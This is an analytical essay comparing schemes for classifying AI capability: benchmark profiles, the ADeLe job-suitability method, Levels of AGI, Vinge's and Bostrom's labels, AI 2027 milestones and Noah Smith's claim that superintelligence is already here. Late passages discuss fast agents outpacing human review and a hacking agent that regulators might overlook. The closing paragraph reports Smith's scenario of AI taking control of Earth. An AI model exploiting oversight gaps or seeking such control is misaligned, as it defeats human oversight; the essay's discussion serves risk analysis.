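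The best models outscore experts on individual science tests. On a chemistry benchmark, the best model scored 80.9% and experts scored 43.3%. The best model also led experts by 87.5% to 60.5% on a biology benchmark, and by 94.6% to 81.2% on the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond. But the calculation also places every model since 2023 above the human tiers in science, and few people would say that the chatbots of 2023 were better at science than expert scientists. The Lab concludes that these benchmarks mostly reward recall across a whole field, which is different from doing research.

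The comparison on agentic work is based on only a few human measurements. If recent progress continued, the best models would overtake committees of experts by mid-2027, though the range of uncertainty spans years.

Fluid intelligence here means solving unfamiliar abstract puzzles. The Lab predicted that models would match domain experts at this in spring 2027 and pass top performers in mid-2028. This part of the profile is probably out of date, because GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November on ARC-AGI-2, one of the three benchmarks that define the ability. The experts' lead has probably shrunk and may have disappeared.

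People's lead over language models in legacy question answering is probably an artifact of the data. The eight benchmarks that define this ability most clearly are old and fairly easy, and nobody had run them on a model newer than mid-2024. Many of the older models already scored around 90%.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The Lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark. The average test-taker had about six scores, which is very little information for estimating four abilities. Without further assumptions, different runs of the calculation produced two different sets of abilities.

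The Lab therefore added two assumptions. The first was that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and committees at least as good as their members. The second was that each new release in a family of models would likely improve on the last, with larger improvements after longer gaps. Scores could override the second assumption but not the first. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four abilities. With three abilities instead of four, the runs still split into two groups.

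Both assumptions are sensible, but they fix some results in advance. The calculation can't show that generalists are better than experts at some kind of puzzle, because the Lab has assumed they aren't. And if a new model has taken only two or three tests, its estimated abilities partly reflect the assumption that new models are better than old ones.

Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently from the other six, on average 2.71 units lower for agentic capabilities and 0.71 units higher for fluid intelligence. Both groups of runs fit the known scores equally well. The best models ranked higher than average people on fluid intelligence in the six runs but lower in the four, where they were also close to passing every human tier on agentic work.

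The science result is much more stable, since the two groups of runs placed people almost identically in science. This profile is therefore good evidence that models have more scientific knowledge than experts, but weaker evidence about whether they are better than an average person at new puzzles. Better human baselines would do more to answer that second question than refining the formula further.

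### Predicting performance on new tasks

A profile is most useful if it predicts how a system will do on tasks it hasn't been tested on. The Lab checked this by leaving out known scores and predicting them from the rest. On its measure of predictive accuracy, profiles with four abilities beat profiles with one by about 1,000 points. They beat four-ability profiles built without the added assumptions by only 107 points, so most of the improvement came from having more abilities.

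This is good evidence that a single number leaves out something real. But the calculation estimates a benchmark's weights and difficulty from other models' scores on it, so the four abilities alone can't predict the result on a task that no model has attempted.

A method called ADeLe avoids this problem by rating the tasks themselves. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, explain the idea with a high jumper. An athlete's 85% success rate doesn't help much in predicting the next jump, because the bar may have been low. If the athlete can reliably clear two metres and no more, we can predict a failure at three metres even though the athlete has never tried that height.

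To build an AI system's capability profile, experts first write a scale for each ability, describing what a question at each level demands. A language model then uses the scales to rate thousands of benchmark questions. Researchers use the system's right and wrong answers to estimate the level at which it starts to fail on each ability. They can rate a new task in the same way before any system has attempted it.

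Prunty and colleagues had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate how much each question demanded each of 18 abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. Using language models to rate questions that other language models have to answer may seem circular, but the researchers reply that the raters only apply criteria that people wrote, and that earlier research found good agreement between such raters and human experts. The two models' ratings were almost unrelated for attention and for remembering to do something later, so the researchers dropped both abilities. They merged the other 16 into eight groups, because questions that demanded one ability often demanded others.

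Prunty and colleagues used 19,535 questions to profile six models from Google and OpenAI, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and o4-mini. The profiles had much the same shape. All the models were strong in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak in planning and in reasoning about objects and actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strongest overall and had a large lead in planning. None of the six is among the leading models of late 2026.

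The shape of these profiles depends heavily on the ratings. Averaged over the six models, accuracy was 59.0% on questions that required factual knowledge and 57.3% on those that required planning, yet the estimated level for factual knowledge was about 37 times as high as the one for planning. This gap may be correct. More than 90% of the questions required both abilities, so the calculation separates them by measuring how success falls as each demand rises. But if the raters misjudged how much planning a question needs, the estimate could be far off. There were also no questions at level 5 and few at level 4, so the highest estimates go beyond what the questions could test directly.

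The researchers tested the method on 20 simulated systems whose abilities they had chosen. It recovered the pattern of strengths and weaknesses well, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated values. But the simulated systems followed the same formula that the method assumes, so the test shows that the calculation works if the formula is right, not that real language models follow the formula.

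The next step was to find out which abilities people's jobs require. After quality checks, the study had answers from 410 employees in fields ranging from warehouse work to programming. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job. For each activity, they then divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and remembering how to do things got the most points for nearly every activity. Different jobs rely on similar core abilities and differ mainly in which additional ones they require, such as social understanding for work with other people.

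Prunty and colleagues combine these points with a system's profile to calculate how suitable it is for an activity. The result again depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. Suppose two abilities matter equally, and one system has levels of 9 and 1 while another has 4 and 4. The uneven system has the higher ordinary average, 5 to 4, but the even system has the higher geometric mean (the square root of the two levels multiplied together), 4 to 3. The study uses a weighted geometric mean, which penalises weaknesses more than an ordinary average does but doesn't base the result on the weakest ability alone.

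The suitability score ranks systems and activities, but it isn't a probability of success. Employees said how important each ability was, not how much of it the work required. Planning might be the most important ability for both packing a suitcase and evacuating a hospital, but the evacuation needs far more of it. Rating individual work tasks with the ADeLe scales would solve this, but Prunty and colleagues found that impractical for most jobs. They recommend using the scores to choose which uses of AI to try out, but not as a substitute for a trial.

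Burnell and colleagues also see profiles as a supplement to testing a system on the actual work. For example, they expect that a system that can't plan will struggle with long tasks, but they say researchers still need to demonstrate such links. So the best evidence that profiles predict anything comes from benchmark scores, and whether they predict success at a job is still largely untested.

### Speed, copies and cost

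Of these four teams, only Hendrycks and colleagues treat speed as a separate ability. Their ten speed tests compare a system with an average well-educated adult and are worth one point each. GPT-5 passed three of them: reading, writing and simple arithmetic. It failed the other seven, which include reacting to a signal, comparing two pictures or sounds, and moving a mouse pointer. Khoja and Hiscott add that GPT-5 sometimes reasons at length about simple tasks, which slows it down further.

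A model that reads thousands of times faster than a person scores 3 out of 10 for speed because the points for each test are capped. Reading slightly faster than an adult and reading a whole book in seconds both earn one point. The score is a useful reminder that language models can be slow at things people do without thinking, but it can't measure the huge speed advantage that defines weak superhumanity.

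Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They still consider it essential to judging a system's usefulness, since an assistant that books a flight in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. In the Lab's four-ability calculation, the same model at two effort settings is treated as two separate test-takers, so extra thinking time can change a profile, but the profile doesn't show the time itself. Prunty and colleagues recorded how many hours a week employees spend on each activity, but their profiles of AI systems don't include how long a system would take.

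None of the four profiles includes the number of copies or the cost. DeepMind's approach of testing whole systems could cover a team of agents, but a reader couldn't tell from the ten percentiles alone whether one agent or 10,000 had produced them. Hendrycks and colleagues leave economic measures to others because they want to define a human-level mind rather than a profitable product. A user who compared Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra by ability alone would not learn that Claude took about three times as long per task in Artificial Analysis' tests. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring response speed across all the faculties, which would put a time next to each of the ten scores.

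## Comparing the ways to classify a language model

A profile with a time next to each score describes a system in detail but doesn't put it in a class. People often need a class because they eventually have to make a yes-or-no decision. For example, a regulator has to decide whether a model needs a safety review before release, and a hospital has to decide whether a model may read scans.

A useful classification would meet four criteria. Two people who know the same facts about a system should classify it the same way. The classification should help them predict how the system will do on tasks it hasn't been given yet. It should show what more computing power would change, because an operator can buy more computing power in a day but can't buy better judgment. It should also support a decision about risk or use. These criteria conflict, because a one-word label is easy to act on but predicts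 little about an uneven system, while a long list of scores predicts more but leaves the reader to decide what to do.

### Five schemes and four systems

The table applies five schemes to four systems. The simulated brain is hypothetical, but Bostrom used that kind of system to explain speed superintelligence. The small fast model is Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash or a similar model. Claude Fable 5.2 runs as a single copy at its highest effort setting, and the team is the one that found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. "Weak" and "strong" are short for weakly and strongly superhuman.

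| Scheme | Human brain run 1,000 times faster | Small fast model | Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | Team of 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge's two labels | Weak | Neither | Neither, or strong if one ability is enough | Neither, or strong if one proof is enough |
| Bostrom's three forms | Speed | None | None | Collective in form, but below the threshold |
| Levels of AGI | Depends on the person, perhaps Emerging | Probably Emerging | Roughly Competent | Untested outside mathematics |
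| Weak or strong for each ability | Weak in all | Weak in simple writing, neither in hard reasoning | Weak in programming, possibly strong in breadth, neither in judging finished work | Possibly strong in mathematics, untested elsewhere |
| Profile with speed, copies and cost | The person's own scores, 1,000 times the speed, one copy, unknown cost | Lower scores, 304 tokens per second, low cost | 74% on Humanity's Last Exam, 41% of freelance projects, 41.5 minutes per task, $40 per million output tokens | One famous proof, 88 hours, 10,000 copies, several million dollars |

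Only the simulated brain clearly fits Vinge's labels and Bostrom's forms, since it differs from a person only in speed. Claude Fable 5.2 is harder to place because Vinge didn't specify how many of a mind's abilities have to exceed a person's, so two people with the same test results could reasonably disagree about it. If they agree on the strict reading, they would classify Fable as "neither", the same as the small model, although Fable is far more capable.

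Bostrom's scheme has the same problem with Fable but does better with the team, because it at least has a word for many minds working together. With the team, it is also unclear whether to count OpenAI's staff as part of the system, since they kept redirecting the agents. If we count them, the system that found the proof wasn't entirely an AI, and if we don't, we are classifying agents that never worked alone.

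The profile avoids these disputes, but it is easy to fill in carelessly. Anthropic reported Fable's freelance score at high effort, while Artificial Analysis timed the model at its highest setting, so the entry in the table combines two settings. The profile should have a separate entry for each setting.

### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, proposed a grid that separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. The columns are "narrow", for a clearly limited set of tasks, and "general", for a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. The rows are levels of performance. An Emerging system is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, and an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile. Level 4 requires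 the 99th percentile, and level 5, Superhuman, requires outperforming everyone.

The two columns handle specialised programs better than Vinge's labels do, because AlphaFold can count as superhuman in the narrow column without counting as a superhuman mind.

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its competitors as Emerging AGI. The models were already Competent at short essays and simple programming, but not at most tasks. A revised version from September 2025 renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but kept the 2023 ratings, so its ratings can't be used to place Fable. The table's "roughly Competent" is based on Fable's score of 41% on the Remote Labor Index. Fable would rank much higher on exam questions.

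A general system's level is the minimum it achieves on most tasks. If "most" means more than half, this rule can give nearly identical systems very different levels. Suppose there are 100 tasks. A system that is Superhuman on 51 and Emerging on 49 is rated Superhuman overall, while one that is Superhuman on 49 and Emerging on 51 is rated Emerging. The two differ on two tasks but are four levels apart. Even the higher-rated system is no better than an unskilled person at almost half of the tasks.

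The simulated brain gets an odd result for a different reason. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its programming against programmers and its translations against translators. The average person programs much worse than the median programmer, so a faithful copy of that person's brain could fall short of Competent AGI on most specialised tasks, despite having a complete human mind. At 1,000 times normal speed, the copy could study for three years in about 26 hours and reach a higher level, but the grid doesn't measure speed, number of copies or cost.

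The ratings in the grid are also approximate, because nobody has agreed on a standard list of tasks. Morris and colleagues wanted developers to publish a model's mixture of levels along with its overall rating. Google DeepMind has since moved further in that direction with a ten-faculty profile. Burnell and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the 2023 paper, present the profile as the next step after the Levels of AGI.

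### Weak and strong for each ability

Vinge's labels work better if we apply them to one ability at a time. An ability is weakly superhuman if the system uses it about as well as a capable person but much faster. It is strongly superhuman if no person could match the system in any amount of time. An ability gets neither label if the system is worse at it than people are.

If we classify each ability separately, Claude Fable 5.2 is weakly superhuman at much of its programming. It might be strongly superhuman at connecting facts from distant fields, though nobody can prove that a sped-up person would never find the same connections. It is neither weakly nor strongly superhuman at judging whether its own work is finished. With this method, we don't have to decide how many abilities must exceed a person's. A calculator counts as superhuman only at arithmetic.

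But the scheme needs a list of abilities, and researchers disagree about what belongs on it. The scheme also doesn't specify how the abilities combine. Suppose a person takes three hours to produce a report, with one hour each for research, writing and deciding what to leave out. A system that does the research and the writing 60 times faster finishes both in two minutes. If it can't decide what to leave out, a person still has to spend an hour on that, so the report takes 62 minutes instead of 180, which is less than three times faster.

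### What the two labels are still good for

A profile records what a system fails at, but usually not whether it would succeed with more time, which is the question behind Vinge's distinction. For a language model, the answer determines whether it is worth paying for more computing power.

A tester can check whether a model needs more time or more ability by letting it reason longer on the tasks it failed. If its failure rate falls from 40% to 20% and then to 10% as the reasoning doubles each time, the model mostly needed more time. If the rate falls only to 38% and then to 37%, more time barely helps, and the operator needs a better model or a person.

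GPT-6 Astra's scores at different effort settings suggest that real models can move from one pattern to the other. Its score on the Intelligence Index rose by about nine points per doubling of time from low to high effort, but by less than two points per doubling from high to maximum. Most of the failures that remained at high effort were probably not caused by a lack of time.

A language model can fail at a task because it lacks memory, even if the model itself is good enough. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% once it could keep its reasoning between moves, so most of what it had lacked was access to its own earlier work. Vinge didn't have to consider this, because a person who thinks faster still remembers what happened a minute ago. To apply the distinction between faster and better minds to language models, a tester would therefore have to vary memory as well as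 time.

The other argument for the labels concerns risk. Vinge's prisoner is no cleverer than its masters, so speed alone makes it dangerous. The same reasoning applies to speedups far below a million to one. At the speedup of 8.5 that Wang and colleagues measured, an agent that a supervisor checks once a day can do about 204 hours of human work between checks, or more than five working weeks. A team of 10,000 such agents could do about a thousand working years. Nobody could review that much work in a day, even if each piece were easy to understand.

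This is a good reason to keep asking about speed, but we can do that without labeling the whole mind. An agent that breaks into computer systems needs to be fast and good at finding software flaws, but it doesn't need to be able to write a funny poem. If it fell short of people in other ways, "weakly superhuman" would be the wrong term for it, and a regulator who relied on the term might overlook the agent.

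The same gap causes trouble for people who want to use a model. Someone told that a system is superhuman will probably expect it to be at least adequate at everything, as a human expert in one subject usually is at everyday tasks. Fable's 182-page research paper would surprise them. Whether the paper was usable depended on the weak point, which a reader could not have predicted from any overall label.

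### How forecasters describe future systems

Some forecasters specify quality, speed and number of copies separately. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did so in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and mathematics. It can work on its own for days or weeks, and it takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The computing power used to train it can run millions of copies, which work separately or together. Amodei summarized this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and used nearly the same definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

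We can compare each part with the evidence separately. Agents in 2025 were already close to the lower end of Amodei's speed range on tasks they could complete, and models read much faster than the upper end. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI suggests that a large company may also be close to Amodei's number of copies. Existing models most clearly fail the quality requirement. The best have helped prove theorems that no Nobel laureate could, but in November 2026 they were still worse than experts at judging their own work.

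The *AI 2027* scenario uses numbers for all three. Its first milestone is a "superhuman coder". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) requires such a system to do the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The speed condition applies to the time taken to complete a task, so an agent that writes slowly but wastes no effort could meet it. *Timelines Forecast* puts the agents of early 2025 at roughly five times human speed on METR's tasks.

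*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines three further milestones. The table's last column gives the paper's estimates of how much faster AI software would improve with each system than without any AI help.

| Milestone | Quality | Speed and copies | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best engineer, at coding only | 30 times each | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best researcher, at all of AI research | 30 times each | 25 times |
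| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far above the best researcher | 30 times each | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | Far above the best professional at every cognitive task | Apparently the same | 2,000 times |

Speed and the number of copies stay the same from one milestone to the next, so only breadth or quality changes. In Vinge's terms, the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher are weakly superhuman within one profession. The two later stages are meant to be better than any sped-up researcher.

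Kokotajlo and Lifland expect speed and copies alone to achieve surprisingly little. A company with 1,000 researchers could run 30,000 superhuman coders, each 30 times as fast as its best engineer, giving it the coding capacity of 900,000 such engineers. Yet research would be only five times as fast, because experiments take time to run and people would still have to choose them and interpret the results. A system that could also choose experiments well would make research 25 times as fast, even with the same speed and number of copies.

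They also expected improving quality to be the hard part. They estimated that people working without AI help would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, with an 80% range from 2.3 to 380 years. Lifland estimated that making a human-level coder 30 times faster and cheap enough to run in large numbers would take about seven months at the 2024 pace of progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that all of these figures depend heavily on intuition.

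*Takeoff Forecast* uses the differences among people to measure how far a mind is above them. It defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one that is twice as far above the best researcher at the company as the best researcher is above the median one. For example, if the best researcher's work is worth eight times the median researcher's, the gap between them is three doublings. Twice that gap is six doublings, so the AI's work would be worth 64 times the best researcher's.

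But Kokotajlo and Lifland also describe the AI as "2 doublings more above" the best researcher, which would make five doublings, or 32 times. The two descriptions agree only if the best researcher is two doublings above the median. The unit also depends on the field, since the best novelist may be further above the median than the best accountant is. Still, this is more definite than Bostrom's "vastly" smarter, and someone could in principle check it.

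### From fixed numbers to a company's choice

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, has changed its definitions since April 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the superhuman coder with an "Automated Coder" that can take over the work of an AI company's entire coding staff. It also added a milestone for AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence now has to be far better than the best people at "virtually all" cognitive tasks instead of every one, so a single odd weakness no longer disqualifies a system.

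By August 2026, the test for an Automated Coder was whether the leading company would give up its human software engineers rather than stop using the AI for coding (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the superhuman AI researcher in a similar way, as AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world with no AI.

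A choice like this gives one answer per system, and the company automatically takes quality, speed, number of copies and cost into account. It also takes weaknesses into account. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a forum discussion of the earlier definitions, points out that a system has to match people even at the ability that would otherwise hold everything up. A company that dismissed its engineers would soon discover any such weakness. But a slow, brilliant system and a fast, ordinary one that runs in huge numbers could both pass, and extra computing power might help them in very different ways.

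It is also hard to tell from test scores how close a system is to passing. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic used the same definition of a superhuman coder, but Lifland thought it would need a time horizon of 10 years on METR's tasks, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder.

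They now prefer to measure uplift, which is how many times faster human engineers work with AI help. Kokotajlo estimated in August that the uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. At that rate, the part above 1 would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or 21 months, reaching the Automated Coder level in May 2028.

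Three months later, all the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slowed development. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In August, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had put the chance of AI having so large an effect by November at less than 4%. The forecasts haven't been stable, even though a careful definition makes it clear what they are about.

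### The view that superintelligence is already here

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Superintelligence is already here, today* that AI doesn't need to reach any further milestone to count as superintelligent. He says computers have had superhuman speed and memory for decades but lacked language, concepts and pattern recognition, which language models supplied at roughly human level. He thinks the combination can do mental work that no person can, such as reading a whole scientific literature in minutes or being an expert in every complex subject at once.

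Smith's evidence includes an experiment that connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find cheaper ways of producing a protein. The system tested 6,000 combinations in each round. A person might test 20 to 30 in a good month, and at that rate would need about 20 years for one round. Production costs fell by 40%. Much of the gain came from the number of experiments, so the result fits Smith's picture of ordinary reasoning at machine speed.

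This is close to Vinge's weak superhumanity and has the same weak point, which is the assumption that the reasoning is human-level in every way that matters. Smith accepts that AI is uneven but replies that people are too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people and rabbits have better hearing, yet nobody concludes that people aren't intelligent. The reply shows that a superior mind doesn't have to be better at everything, but not that language models already have the kind of lead over people that people have over rabbits.

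Smith also suspects that AI may never get much better than the most thoughtful people at taste, judgment and intuition, because people may already be near the limit of what is possible. If so, no system will ever be strongly superhuman in every ability. Under the strict reading of Vinge's labels, even an AI that had solved every open problem in mathematics would then not count as strongly superhuman, and the term would have no use.

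Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a related claim in a *Nature* piece titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. A later Noahpinion essay quotes Clifford Sosin's view that superintelligence arrived but "turned out to be kind of incremental". If a system can be superintelligent and leave most of the economy largely unchanged, we can't predict much about the next system from the label, so it is a poor basis for decisions.

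Smith's argument about danger depends on other properties. Smith bets that AI could take control of the Earth today if it had permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and a fully automated supply chain for making more AI. To prevent that, Smith suggests restricting at least one of these three. A government could do this without deciding whether existing models are superintelligent, but it would need to know how much each model can remember, what it can control, and how long it can work without a person.
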